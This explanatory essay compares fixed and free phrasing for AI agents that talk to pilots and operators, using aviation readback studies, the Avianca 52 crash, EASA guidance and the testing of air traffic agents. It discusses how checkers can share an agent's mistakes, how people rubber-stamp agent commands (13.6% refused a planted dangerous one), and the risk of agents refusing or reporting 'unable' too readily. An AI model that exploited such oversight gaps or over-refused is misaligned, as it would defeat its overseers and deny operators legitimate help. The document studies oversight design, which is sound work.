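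Chung gives two worked examples of readback but no error rates for it. In one, the controller cleared a flight to descend to flight level 110, the pilot read back 130, and comparing the marked values revealed the difference. Three successive calls to the model, enough to transcribe and mark an exchange, took about 2.4 seconds. Chung also cites a comparison by Pilmannová and colleagues in which people judged 95.6% of readbacks correctly and an automatic system judged 59.9% correctly.

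### Dropped conditions

A checker that scores well on average may still miss the errors that do the most harm. *Beyond Semantic Accuracy* (Chang, Pham and colleagues, August 2026) measured this with 500 real controller messages and 1,000 readbacks. Forty controllers from China, Singapore and India rated, from 0 to 10, how serious it would be to lose each kind of information. Call signs, altitudes and runways averaged about 8.8, headings 7.2, conditions 5.1 and radio frequencies 3.9.

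Chang and colleagues turned these ratings into weights, w, and built a score in which getting minor details right can't make up for losing a major one. Let m be 1 for each item that the model recovers and 0 for each that it misses. The score for an instruction is:

exp( Σ w log(m + 0.00001) / Σ w )

In their example, a message contains a call sign (weight 1), a heading (0.8), a frequency (0.4) and the name of the next controller (0.2). If the model misses only the frequency, an ordinary weighted average gives 0.83 and the new score gives 0.15. If it misses only the heading, the average is still 0.67, but the new score falls to 0.02.

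GPT-5.4 did best of the eight models tested without examples or extra training. It scored 0.737 on standard matching, which treats all items alike, but 0.541 on the new score. It recovered every required item in 44% of the messages. When Chang and colleagues made conditions optional, its score rose from 0.541 to 0.713, so much of the loss came from missed conditions.

The low scores partly reflect strict marking. A model had to start and end each phrase exactly where the human annotators did, and GPT-5.4 lost credit for many headings whose numbers it had kept but placed under the wrong label. In a sample of 93 messages with numerical headings, it preserved the number in 86. Still, when controllers rated whether 200 of the models' outputs kept the instruction's meaning, their ratings correlated more strongly with the new score (0.68) than with standard matching (0.44).

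Chang and colleagues constructed the 1,000 readbacks from the controllers' messages to test whether models could tell correct readbacks from wrong ones. There were 100 of each of ten types, such as readbacks with a wrong altitude, a missing condition or a harmless "uh". The researchers did not test GPT-5.4 on this task. Other models, given only instructions, were correct 71 to 79% of the time. This is a poor result, because 700 of the readbacks were wrong and a program that rejected everything would have scored 70%.

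Training helped a great deal. After training on 2,853 similar examples, three small models (Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B) assigned the correct level of risk to 90.6% to 93.6% of the readbacks. But they rated the risk too low in 6 to 8% of cases. They had also trained on errors that the researchers constructed in the same ten categories, so they may do worse on pilots' real mistakes.

Before training, models that understood instructions about equally well could differ widely in how they judged risk. GPT-4o mini and Qwen-Plus scored nearly the same on understanding (0.338 and 0.343), but GPT-4o mini understated the risk in 46% of readbacks and Qwen-Plus in only 5%. A designer who tests only whether an agent understands instructions would not see this difference.

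Dropped conditions were among the hardest errors to identify. Suppose a controller says "climb to flight level 350 after RIVER", where RIVER is a point on the route, and the pilot reads back "climb to flight level 350". Every word of the readback matches the instruction, and the readback is itself a valid instruction, but it permits the climb too early. To find the error, a checker has to notice the missing condition while ignoring the units, greetings and airline names that pilots harmlessly leave out. Conditions also take many forms ("when ready", "on conversion", "until four miles"), so a checker can't look for one kind of word.

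Three models without extra training had F1 scores of 0.08, 0.20 and 0.38 on missing conditions, and between 0.62 and 0.78 on call sign errors. Worked examples in the prompt help models find conditions in the controller's message. With them, the share of conditions recovered exactly rose from 19% to 59%, averaged over four models.

A fixed format would make the task easier for an agent's own messages. ICAO already has controllers state the condition of a conditional clearance at the start and again at the end. If an agent always put its condition in the same place and required the operator to repeat it there, ordinary code could check that the place wasn't empty.

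### When the checker shares the mistake

Suppose a controller asks an agent to tell Fastair 345 to climb after RIVER, and the agent misses the condition. It tells the pilot to climb, the pilot correctly reads back "climb", and the agent finds that the readback matches its own message. Checking the readback more carefully would not help, because the error happened earlier, between the controller and the agent. Only a restatement to the controller or a check against the controller's original words could have caught it.

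A second program could make that check, but it may fail on the same messages. Suppose that in separate tests the agent drops 10% of conditions and the second program overlooks 10% of dropped conditions. If the two fail independently, 1% of conditions are lost without warning. If they are copies of one model and fail on the same phrases, the loss could be close to 10%, and the second program would catch almost none of the dropped conditions. Testing each program separately won't reveal this correlated failure, so designers have to count how often both fail on the same message.

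Helmke and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation assumes independence that doesn't fully hold, since the software uses the controller's message to help recognise the pilot's reply. The software also matches the call sign it recognises to the closest one on radar. If it recognises "speed bird two alfa four" and the only similar aircraft is BAW3A4, it selects BAW3A4 with less confidence. This usually repairs a recognition error, but it is also a mechanical version of expectation bias. If a pilot really did say the wrong call sign, the software may correct it before comparing the two messages.

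They suggest running several speech recognisers and raising an alarm only if all of them extract the same commands. This would reduce false alarms, because different recognisers seldom make the same error. It would also miss more real errors, because a single recogniser that disagreed could block an alarm, and it would give no protection when all of them misrecognise an accent in the same way.

SCOPE's language model sees the classifier's answer before making its own decision, so it can rely on that answer. When Deng and colleagues gave the language model no examples, the 4-billion-parameter version was right 85% of the time and the 8-billion version 76%. They explain that smaller models tend to follow the classifier's label, while the larger one reasoned poorly on its own. Where the smaller model just repeated the label, it gave no second opinion, so designers who want one should have the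 second model answer before it sees the first model's answer.

Checking against different information gives better protection than reading the same words again. *Formal, Executable and Explainable Runtime Monitoring of Spoken Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes a monitor that turns procedures into formal rules with deadlines and links each alarm to the broken rule and the evidence. On real radio traffic, it had an F1 score of 0.85. In reconstructions of accidents, it also used surveillance data or observations from on board the aircraft. A monitor that had the original clearance and radar data could detect Fastair 345 leaving its level before reaching RIVER, even if the agent and the pilot had agreed on every word. The climb would already have begun, but the controller could still stop it.

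## When no permitted message fits

A speaker who has only a fixed list of messages must sometimes choose between silence and a false statement. Radio phraseology lets speakers avoid this choice by including a few words for repairing or refusing a message and allowing plain language when those words aren't enough.

### Words that repair or refuse

The phraseology includes "unable" and "disregard" as well as the familiar "say again", "stand by" and "negative". A pilot says "unable" when they can't comply with an instruction or clearance, and normally adds the reason. "Disregard" means the listener should ignore a message. A controller withdrawing a clearance says "cancel" instead.

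Suppose an aircraft's altitude sensor has failed, and a controller asks the agent on board for the aircraft's altitude. If every permitted reply contains a number, the agent has to invent one, and constrained decoding will hide how little probability the model gave that number. Similarly, if a screen offers a nurse only an "accept" button, the nurse may press it just to clear the message. The text link between controllers and pilots avoids this by including "unable" and "standby" alongside "wilco", so pilots can reply truthfully when they can't comply or don't have an answer yet.

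An AI agent needs similar messages, and each should trigger a definite next step.

| Agent's message | When the agent sends it | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| "Say again heading" | It could not make out part of an order | The operator repeats that part; after two failures, the agent shows on screen what it heard |
| "Stand by, ten seconds" | It needs more time | A delay with a deadline, then an answer or "unable" |
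| "Unable, altitude data lost" | It can't obey or can't give a true answer | The operator decides what to do |
| "Disregard last message" | It sent something wrong | The operator confirms; if they have already acted, the agent sends a new instruction |
| "Your decision" | It can't choose between the options | Handover to a person, with the data the agent still trusts |
| "Plain message" | No permitted message can express something important | Free text in short sentences |

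"Stand by" needs a deadline because the operator can't tell a slow agent from one that has stopped working. "Unable" needs a reason because an operator will react differently to lost data than to an order the agent considers dangerous. A handover needs to leave the operator enough time to understand the situation, so a handover with ten seconds left is only a refusal.

Designers also have to prevent the agent from using these messages too readily. It could fall back on "Unable", as the models in the San Francisco test did with "Roger". Testers should count how often the agent refuses when a permitted message would have been true.

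### Avianca 52

On 25 January 1990, Avianca 52, a Boeing 707 flying from Colombia to New York, ran out of fuel and crashed on Long Island, killing 73 of the 158 people on board. The NTSB's *Avianca, the Airline of Columbia, Boeing 707-321B, HK 2016, Fuel Exhaustion* (1991) reconstructs the radio traffic. Bad weather had delayed arrivals at Kennedy airport, and controllers had kept the flight in three holding patterns for a total of 77 minutes.

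At 20:44, during the third hold, a controller told the crew to expect to wait until 21:05. The first officer, who made all the radio calls, answered "I think we need priority". The controller asked how long the flight could hold and which alternate airport it had. The first officer asked him to stand by, and a minute later said they could hold for about five minutes. He named Boston as the alternate but said he thought it was full of traffic. The controller asked him to "say again" the alternate, and the first officer answered that they could no longer go to Boston because "we run out of fuel now".

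In the same second, an assisting controller began phoning to arrange the flight's approach and missed that answer. He told the approach controllers that the flight could hold for only five more minutes, and asked whether they could take it or he should prepare it to divert to its alternate airport. He did not mention "priority" or the fuel. Within half a minute, the first controller cleared the flight to Kennedy. Both controllers believed they had given the crew what it wanted, and the crew probably believed the controllers understood its situation.

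The approach controllers handled the flight routinely and even had it fly a full circle to make room for other traffic. At 21:09 the flight engineer told his colleagues, "they are giving us priority."

The crew abandoned their first landing attempt at 21:23, after meeting wind shear and failing to see the runway. The captain told the first officer to say they were in an emergency. The first officer read back a heading to the tower and added that they were running out of fuel. The tower controller said "okay" and passed the flight back to approach control without mentioning the fuel. The captain repeated his order and asked whether the first officer had carried it out. The first officer replied, "Yes sir, I already advised him."

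The first officer also told the next controller that they were running out of fuel. The controller proposed to take them 15 miles northeast before turning them back, and asked if that was fine "with you and your fuel". "I guess so thank you very much," the first officer answered. Six minutes later the engines began to fail, and he again asked for "priority".

The standard declarations were "Mayday" for distress and "pan-pan" for urgency. For a less serious fuel shortage, Avianca's route manual described a "minimum fuel" advisory, which meant that the flight couldn't accept undue delay but wasn't requesting priority. The first officer used none of these phrases and never said "emergency". Controllers told investigators that they would have responded immediately to "Mayday", "pan-pan" or "emergency", but that "priority" required no specific response. Their handbook defined "priority" as precedence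 by urgency or importance.

The NTSB's board listed a lack of standard, understandable terms for low fuel among the contributing factors. Christopher Hart, a board member, dissented on that point because "Mayday" and "emergency" already existed and the pilots hadn't used them. The cockpit recording supports him. The captain had chosen the right word, but the first officer left it out when paraphrasing his order.

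The radio transcript also supports the opposite criticism, that controllers depended too much on hearing the phrase. The first officer told controllers at three facilities in plain English that the plane was running out of fuel, saying so at least four times in all. The NTSB considered the controllers' handling proper given what they had heard, and thought the first two could reasonably assume that the flight had five minutes before it would have to leave for its alternate. But the board was concerned that controllers had attached no significance to "priority", and said they must clarify confusing transmissions. Another board member, Jim Burnett, dissented because he thought the report dealt inadequately with failures in air traffic control, including the tower's failure to pass on the remark about fuel.

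The first officer may have thought he was using the standard word. Boeing's bulletins told crews with very little fuel to request "priority handling", and Avianca's procedures also used "priority". An Avianca captain testified that the airline's instructors left Boeing's training with the impression that "priority" and "emergency" meant the same to controllers. According to a news report, *New Disclosure Avianca Crash* (1990), a captain also told investigators that the airline did not train crews to use specific words when they ran low on fuel.

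In February 1990 the NTSB asked the FAA to make sure that pilots knew the standard phraseology and that controllers asked about ambiguous messages. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1991) called for a shared glossary of fuel terms. For example, "emergency low fuel" could mean that the tanks would be dry in 20 minutes. ICAO introduced defined calls in 2012. "Minimum fuel" now means that any further delay may use up some of the final reserve, and "Mayday fuel" means that the aircraft will land with less than that reserve.

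An AI agent that relays messages could repeat the first officer's mistake if it paraphrased an operator's declaration. It should pass on words such as "emergency" unchanged and show the operator exactly what it sent. When the first officer said, "Yes sir, I already advised him", the captain could not tell which words he had used. But a language model could help as a listener, because it can recognise that "we run out of fuel now" may describe an emergency even without the standard word. It could then ask, "Are you declaring an emergency?"

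### Plain language on the radio

ICAO requires pilots and controllers to use plain language when no standard phrase fits, which works only if both can speak and understand it well enough. In 2003 ICAO therefore adopted language requirements for pilots and controllers on international routes, and these took effect in 2008. Examiners rate candidates from 1 to 6 on pronunciation, structure, vocabulary, fluency, comprehension and interaction, and candidates need at least a 4 in each. At that level, they must usually be able to paraphrase when they lack a word and clear up apparent misunderstandings. *EASA LPRI Implementation* (Italia and Oprandi, 2024) discusses further changes to the European rules, two decades after ICAO adopted its requirements.

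A test of this kind might have helped Avianca 52's captain more than his first officer. The NTSB found that the first officer spoke English well enough for controllers to understand him, but it thought the captain's limited English had probably kept him from noticing what the first officer was leaving out.

At the NTSB's hearing, a captain from another foreign airline spoke of pilots flying into the United States with "200-word vocabularies". The NTSB thought he might be exaggerating, but agreed that such pilots would rely heavily on the words they did know. If one of those words is as vague as "priority", they may have no other way to say what they mean.

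Language models write fluently, but their operators may have barely passed the language test. An agent's free text should therefore use common words, avoid slang and give one fact per sentence. When the approach controller ordered the full circle, he gave a heading and added that he would have to "spin" the flight. The first officer read back only the heading. The NTSB thought the circle should have made clear to the crew that they were getting routine treatment, but the slang may have kept them from seeing this until they were already turning.

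### Why American emergency services moved away from numeric codes

American police forces used to share a single radio channel, and they saved airtime with numeric codes such as "10-4" for "okay". According to the National Institute of Justice's *10-4 No More?* (2010), each department could use its own list because officers rarely spoke to other departments. As a result, according to the US Department of Homeland Security's *Plain Language Guide* (July 2008), "10-88", for example, might be a request for a phone number in one agency and a report that an officer needed help in another.

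The conflicting codes became a serious problem when agencies had to work together. A DHS official said in Wildfire Today's *10-code or “clear text”?* that many of the police and fire crews who went from across the country to help after the attacks of 11 September 2001 could not communicate effectively. He said many agencies had the same difficulty after Hurricane Katrina in 2005.

The National Incident Management System (NIMS) is the common framework for American emergency responders. The NIMS Integration Center's *NIMS and Use of Plain Language* (2006) set out the federal rule that agencies must use plain language in incidents involving other agencies, jurisdictions or professions. Some federal grants depended on compliance. Agencies could keep numeric codes for everyday work, but the center encouraged them to use plain language there too, for practice.

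Government Executive's *Local emergency teams resist plain-language radio rules* (2005) reports that some police officers objected to plain language because suspects standing near a radio would understand it. The National Institute of Justice accepted part of this objection and recommended that departments keep a few private codes, including a standard word or phrase for an officer in trouble.

The new "plain language" was still partly standardised. Neighbouring forces used different abbreviations for a stolen car, such as GLA (grand larceny auto) and GTA (grand theft auto), and the institute suggested that they agree on one term. DHS recommended that trainers emphasise standard phrases and provide cards listing them. The services were replacing closed vocabularies of numbers with a looser vocabulary of ordinary words. An outsider can't guess what "10-88" means but will understand "officer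 needs help" without a list.

The change to plain language rests on reasoning and individual incidents, and these official documents report no measured effect. DHS claims that plain language reduces the chance of error but gives no figures. ASIS International's *Plain Language Not a Communications Panacea* (2009) also traces the problem to codes that differed between agencies, so the change is a poor argument against a shared fixed vocabulary.

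An agent can use message numbers inside its software, but it should show operators the messages in words. Operators also need practice with the agent's free text. The National Institute of Justice warned that officers who use codes every day may lapse into them during a joint emergency response. Likewise, operators who have heard only fixed phrases for a year may struggle the first time the agent says something else.

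### Free and fixed speech in European guidance

In its March 2024 concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) distinguishes "spoken natural language", or ordinary conversation, from "spoken procedural language", which has a restricted vocabulary and a strict syntax. The paper sets out numbered objectives for developers and suggests ways to meet them, in anticipation of binding rules.

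EASA expects procedural language to reduce errors because it leaves less room for interpretation and makes mistakes easier to notice, but it gives no figures to support this. Users must remember the commands and their syntax, and a fixed syntax is less flexible and may make messages that depend on context harder to understand. Natural language requires no special syntax and lets people ask for clarification, but it is easier to misinterpret.

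Most of the objectives for natural language concern repair:

| Objective | What the system should do |
|---|---|
| HF-10 | Process what the user says and acknowledge the user's intention |
| HF-11 | Tell users when they may have misunderstood |
| HF-12 | Detect possible misinterpretation from the user's replies or actions |
| HF-13 | Resolve a confirmed misunderstanding or misinterpretation |
| HF-14 | Avoid interfering with the user's other conversations and tasks |
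| HF-15 | Provide information about its abilities and limits |

HF-16, the only one of these objectives written specifically for procedural language, requires a syntax that users can easily learn and apply.

EASA calls it a "misunderstanding" when a listener doesn't recover everything the speaker literally said, and a "misinterpretation" when the listener fills in the unstated part wrongly. Both are transmission errors. Repeating the message can restore a missing word, but a misinterpretation usually needs an explanation or a question. Avianca 52's first officer kept repeating that the plane was running out of fuel, when he needed to explain that it could not complete another routine approach.

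EASA's suggestions for HF-13 include both kinds of repair. The system might repeat the message with more emphasis, ask a question, add context, or use a display or vibration to draw attention. For HF-12, EASA suggests watching for several similar requests in a short time. A system that did this on Avianca 52's frequencies might have detected the repeated remarks about fuel, if it followed the flight from one controller to the next.

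HF-21 requires that users can turn off natural speech and communicate another way. EASA considers merely muting a degraded system "neither sufficient nor acceptable", because the system must still get its information to the user. HF-22 requires the system to assess how well the dialogue is working. Under HF-23, it must be able to switch between natural and procedural speech according to the dialogue's performance, the situation and the task. The suggested method describes only a switch from natural to procedural speech when performance gets worse.

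In moderate noise, fixed phrases are worth trying before the system abandons speech, unless the operator can safely read a screen. The word-list experiments suggest that a short list would help a person hear the system's messages in such noise. This method seems to conflict with EASA's comments on HF-21, where EASA warns that noise and stressed voices can degrade natural speech, and that procedural speech is then no alternative. EASA is right if the system can no longer recognise speech at all.

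EASA has since published two more proposals. In Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, EASA set out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. The notice covers human factors, AI assurance and ethics, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025). EASA published Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026, with comments open until 12 August. According to EASA (2026), it adds more AI techniques and advanced automation in which the user may be remote or absent.

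EASA mentioned no change to the language objectives in that announcement or in its September paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, which summarised both proposals, but it may not have kept them. The March 2024 wording is best treated as EASA's published thinking at that date, not as a settled requirement.

### When to switch

EASA suggests switching from free to fixed speech when a dialogue degrades, while pilots and controllers switch from fixed to free speech in unusual events. These practices are compatible because fixed phrases help when the listener isn't receiving the words correctly, and plain language helps when the list of phrases doesn't contain the right words.

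An agent could make matters worse by mistaking a gap in its fixed messages for poor dialogue. Suppose something unforeseen happens and the crew ask several questions because the messages don't explain it. If the agent counts these questions as a sign of poor dialogue, it will restrict itself even more strictly to the messages that prompted the questions.

The agent should test the channel and the list of permitted messages separately. Wrong readbacks, requests to "say again" and loud noise suggest a poor channel. To test the list, the agent should check whether the best permitted message is false or omits something the agent knows that would change what the operator does. Questions after a correct readback also suggest that the list is inadequate.

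| | A permitted message fits | No permitted message fits |
|---|---|---|
| Good channel | Use the fixed message | Say "plain message", then use short, ordinary sentences |
| Poor channel | Use the fixed message, ask for a readback, and show it on a screen if possible | Send any true and useful fixed message first, then the missing facts in plain language on the clearest channel |

If both tests fail and there is no second channel, the agent should send one plain fact at a time and ask the operator to restate each important fact in their own words. At the field hospital, repeating "expectant" back would not have revealed its two meanings. If nobody can confirm the message in time, the agent should stop trying to explain and either give a fixed order that is safe without the missing detail or say "unable".

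The agent should also announce every switch, so that listeners know whether to expect a message from the list. It could reasonably wait for a few correct readbacks in a row before treating the channel as good again, so that one lucky exchange doesn't make it switch back and forth.

At 20:46, the crew of Avianca 52 and the controllers had trouble understanding each other, and one controller had stopped listening to the frequency. The vocabulary also lacked an exact phrase for a flight that could hold for five minutes but could no longer reach its alternate. "Minimum fuel" was not a request for priority, and the crew may not yet have thought of their situation as an emergency.

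Under the switching rule, the first officer would have begun with the closest fixed call that was strong enough, "pan-pan, pan-pan, pan-pan". He would then have added short plain sentences: "We cannot reach Boston. We can hold five minutes. We must land at Kennedy." The controller would have restated the problem in his own words. The fixed call would also have helped when the controllers spoke by telephone, because their rules required them to pass on information about an emergency.

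By 21:24 a permitted message did fit, and the rule would have called for "Mayday", but the first officer used plain language. Declaring an emergency at 21:24 would have left less than nine minutes before the first engine failed, compared with 46 minutes at 20:46. The rule can't ensure that a crew recognises an emergency in time. Wording was also only part of the cause. The NTSB also blamed how the crew managed their fuel, and listed poor control of traffic into Kennedy as a contributing factor.

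The thirty-second traffic warning from the first section, in which the fixed message gave a doubtful altitude as fact, is harder to handle if the cockpit is also noisy. The agent should leave out the altitude and say "Fastair 345, turn right immediately, heading 040", which is 11 spoken words and takes between four and five seconds. It can show "other aircraft may be lower than indicated" on the screen at the same time. If the crew read back the wrong heading, the agent should repeat the heading and leave the explanation on the screen.

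The crew may be too busy to read it and will then turn without knowing that the altitude is doubtful. If the agent's records show this happening more than once, the designers should add "level uncertain" to the list and train crews to expect it.

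## What human overseers gain and lose

If crews keep turning without reading "other aircraft may be lower than indicated" on the screen, the designers will find out only if an overseer reviews the agent's records. Fixed messages make much of an overseer's work easier, but they leave out evidence the overseer would want.

### Counting, checking and replaying messages

Ordinary code can count messages from a closed list, compare each one with the rules in force when the agent sent it, and run a new version of the agent on the same situation to see which messages change. With free text, somebody first has to decide whether "you may want to think about turning right" and "a right turn would be sensible" are the same advice. That kind of interpretation caused most of the false alarms from the HAAWAII readback checker. If the agent sends numbered messages, only the operator's half of the conversation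 needs interpreting.

Counts are least informative about the rarest messages. Suppose an agent sends "turn right immediately" twice a year for five years, and all ten orders are correct. Its true error rate could still be as high as 26%, since an agent with that error rate would have about a 5% chance of getting all ten right. An overseer who wants a better estimate has to pool records from many aircraft or use a simulator.

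A good outcome can hide bad practice, as NATS and its partners found when they gave two agents an examination for human controllers. Scoring messages against outcomes can therefore miss bad practice, even though it seems more objective than asking experts.

### Human examiners for air traffic agents

NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute are developing agents that propose clearances to controllers. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) tested two of them, Hawk and Falcon, on simulator exercises from NATS's basic course for trainees. Hawk follows rules drawn partly from interviews with experts, and Falcon searches for efficient flight paths that keep aircraft apart; neither is a language model.

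Each agent controlled traffic in three half-hour exercises that its developers had not seen. An instructor watched, graded the agent in four areas on a four-point scale and wrote a report. A separate assessor then read the reports and decided whether the agent was satisfactory in each area.

| Area | Falcon, January 2025 | Hawk, January 2025 | Hawk, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
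| Controlling | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Planning | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Coordination with other sectors | Satisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |

The assessor's safety comments record no case in which either agent let two aircraft get closer than the rules allow, so an overseer who scored only outcomes would have found no fault with either. Both agents failed because NATS teaches trainees to issue clearances that keep aircraft apart even if the controller says nothing more and a pilot responds late. The assessor found six cases in which Hawk had not done this, and one unsafe clearance.

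Expert grades are noisy too. At least seven instructors independently graded each of 19 runs, some performed by human trainees and some by agents. The average rank correlation between instructors was 0.59, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. They agreed about as well on the agents as on the trainees. This disagreement between instructors is a good reason to have an assessor compare several reports.

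The written reports also showed the developers what to change, which a grade of "Unsatisfactory" alone would not have done. In the first round, the assessor noted three cases in which aircraft had missed the level at which Hawk should have handed them over. The developers changed how Hawk prioritised these levels, and in the second round every aircraft reached its level.

The examination tested whether the agents chose the right instructions. It did not test communication, because the agents sent their clearances through a software interface. An agent that speaks to pilots would also need a test of how it words its instructions.

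### Do reasons help an operator reject bad advice?

An agent limited to fixed messages has little room to argue for its advice. This matters most when the advice is wrong, because a fluent argument can make it sound right. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues tested how AI explanations affected people judging reviews and answering law school admission test questions. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct, and did not make the person and AI together more accurate.

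A similar effect may occur in software that reviews an agent's actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an automated reviewer did better when it could not read the agent's messages or tool outputs.

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues gave 457 American clinicians written cases of patients with breathing failure and asked for diagnoses. The clinicians also saw AI predictions, some of which came from a deliberately biased model. About half of the clinicians were also shown an explanation that highlighted the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced the prediction.

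| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy from 73.0% without AI |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with explanation | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanation | −9.1 points |

The explanations recovered about 2 of the 11 points clinicians lost with the biased model, a difference small enough to be chance. The true effect could have been anything from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. The clinicians answered a survey without a patient present, so the result doesn't show what they would do in an emergency.

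More detail can even make mistakes harder to notice. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues ran experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with help from a model. People who could see how a simple model worked were better at predicting its output, but worse at noticing and correcting its large errors. The researchers thought these participants had too much information to take in, a problem that would presumably be worse for a pilot with only 30 seconds.

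Explanations do help under some conditions. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues had 731 people solve mazes with an AI that was sometimes wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the maze was hard and the explanation made checking the answer much easier than solving the maze alone. A useful reason is therefore one the operator can verify quickly. A pilot who can look out of the window can quickly check "Traffic 10 o'clock, 4 miles", but not three sentences on why a right turn is better than a left turn.

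Another approach is to make people think before they see the advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this on 199 people in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), for instance by asking for the person's own answer first. People accepted fewer wrong recommendations than when they simply saw an explanation, but they liked these designs least. Few operators in time-critical work would have time for this.

### Evidence from people short of time

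Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues found in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2024) that time pressure changes which kind of AI help works best on logic puzzles. People who tended to over-rely on the AI also used the kinds of help differently from those who didn't. A form of explanation that works at a desk may therefore fail in a cockpit, and results averaged over all users may describe few of them.

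An older flight simulation is closer to the choice designers face. In *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection under Time Pressure and Uncertainty* (2001), Sarter and Schroeder had 27 pilots fly 20 approaches each in icing conditions. Nine had no aid, nine had a display that described the icing, and nine had one that gave commands. Both displays helped when they were right, but when they were wrong, pilots did worse than those with no aid, especially with the display that gave commands.

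The groups were small, but the result suggests a danger in fixed messages. A trained operator may obey "Turn right immediately" more readily than a paragraph of advice, even though the order gives no reasons. Limiting the words stops an agent from arguing for an action, but may make operators more likely to defer to its authority. Where time allows, the list should therefore include messages that state facts, such as the position of the traffic, as well as orders.

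Operators can rely on messages too little as well as too much. Many airline crews, for example, respond too weakly to collision-avoidance commands or not at all. Overseers should measure both how often operators follow correct messages and how often they follow wrong ones.

### Whether people understand degrees of doubt

Designers could add a few fixed words for confidence, such as "likely" and "possible", and define each as a range of probabilities. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has done this for years. Its reports use "very likely" to mean a probability of at least 90%. Budescu, Por and colleagues tested such words on more than 10,000 people in 24 countries in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014). Readers generally took the words to mean probabilities closer to 50% than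 the panel intended, but they were more accurate when the sentence also gave the range in figures.

The gap can be much larger for medicines. European guidance used "common" for side effects that affect 1 to 10% of patients. *Comparison of two methods of presenting risk information to patients about the side effects of medicines* (Knapp, Raynor and Berry, 2004) gave 120 patients either the official word or a figure for the risk of two side effects. Patients who read "common" put their chance of constipation at 34% on average, and those who read a figure put it at 8%. For the side effect classed as "rare", the averages were 18% and 2%.

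Operators, unlike these readers, would learn the definitions, so training might narrow the gap. But operators hear "likely" all day with its everyday meaning. A safer fixed message would include a number the operator can use, such as "level uncertain, plus or minus 500 feet".

Wording affects how far people trust an answer. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, gave 404 people answers to medical questions from a fictional AI search engine. When the answers opened with a first-person expression of doubt, people agreed with them less often and were right more often. An impersonal version ("It's not clear, but...") had a weaker effect. Since such small differences matter, designers have good reason to fix and test the wording of doubt rather than let a model vary it.

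The best evidence for time-critical work comes from another icing simulation. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids by Presenting Dynamic System Confidence Information* (2006), McGuirl and Sarter studied 30 pilots with an aid that was sometimes wrong. Some knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while others could see its confidence change during the flight. The second group stalled the aircraft less often and was more likely to reverse a response that wasn't working. A fixed format with no field for confidence would have removed that benefit.

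### Signs that the agent has misread the situation

Free text sometimes reveals a misunderstanding. If an agent writes "turn right to pass behind the Boeing ahead" and the aircraft ahead is an Airbus on another route, the pilot or controller has a reason to doubt the order. The fixed phrase "turn right, heading 040" would leave out the detail that exposes the mistake.

A display can supply the clue without sentences. Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, showed controllers the same two agents, Hawk and Falcon, at work in a simulator. For each aircraft, the display marked the other aircraft that the agent had taken into account. In one case, the controllers saw that Hawk treated a slower aircraft as a hazard although the one behind was only 12 knots faster, a difference they called "basically nothing". From this they could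 tell that Hawk was too cautious about overtaking, a reason they could not have learned from its clearance alone.

Even with the marks, the controllers couldn't understand why Hawk kept giving headings to an aircraft that could have returned to its own navigation. Falcon displayed its complete plans for all the aircraft, which drew the comment that this was "a lot to interpret". These preliminary findings come from controllers thinking aloud and include no error rates, so they show that a display can expose a misjudgment but not how often.

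The marks also reliably showed part of the calculation that produced the clearance, because Hawk marks any aircraft that its rules identify as a risk. A language model's list of the aircraft it had considered might be less reliable. It would be more text from the same model, and somebody would have to check whether those aircraft had affected the order.

A fixed vocabulary makes unforeseen hazards harder for overseers to find. If a drone swarm crosses the approach and the list has no message for it, the agent may send "traffic", and the log will show an ordinary traffic call. If the agent used the "plain message" option described in the previous section, the log would show that something unusual had happened. But when an agent has sent no plain messages in a year, overseers can't tell from the log whether it met nothing unusual or reported unusual events as routine ones. Testers can find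 out by staging hazards that aren't on the list and counting how often the agent sends a plain message. Nobody seems to have published such a count.

### What an approval is worth

Many AI agents ask for permission before they act, which produces a record of human approval for every step, but that record is worth little if people approve without checking the requests.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of a programming agent approve 97% of its requests to run a command but reject 39% of the plans it proposes before starting work. The high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the commands are probably safe and a careful person would approve those too. Users may read plans more carefully because plans are rarer and easier to compare with what they wanted, though some of the rejections are presumably about taste rather than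 danger.

A better test is to plant a request that people should refuse. Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers and replace one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, which could not run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most of the requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a mistake would have had no consequences for them. Still, with a refusal rate this low, human review would have to improve a good deal before approvals meant much.

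The value of an approval can be worked out from these figures. Let d be the share of commands that are dangerous, a the share of dangerous commands that people approve, and s the share of safe commands that they approve. The share of approved commands that are dangerous is:

da / (da + (1 − d)s)

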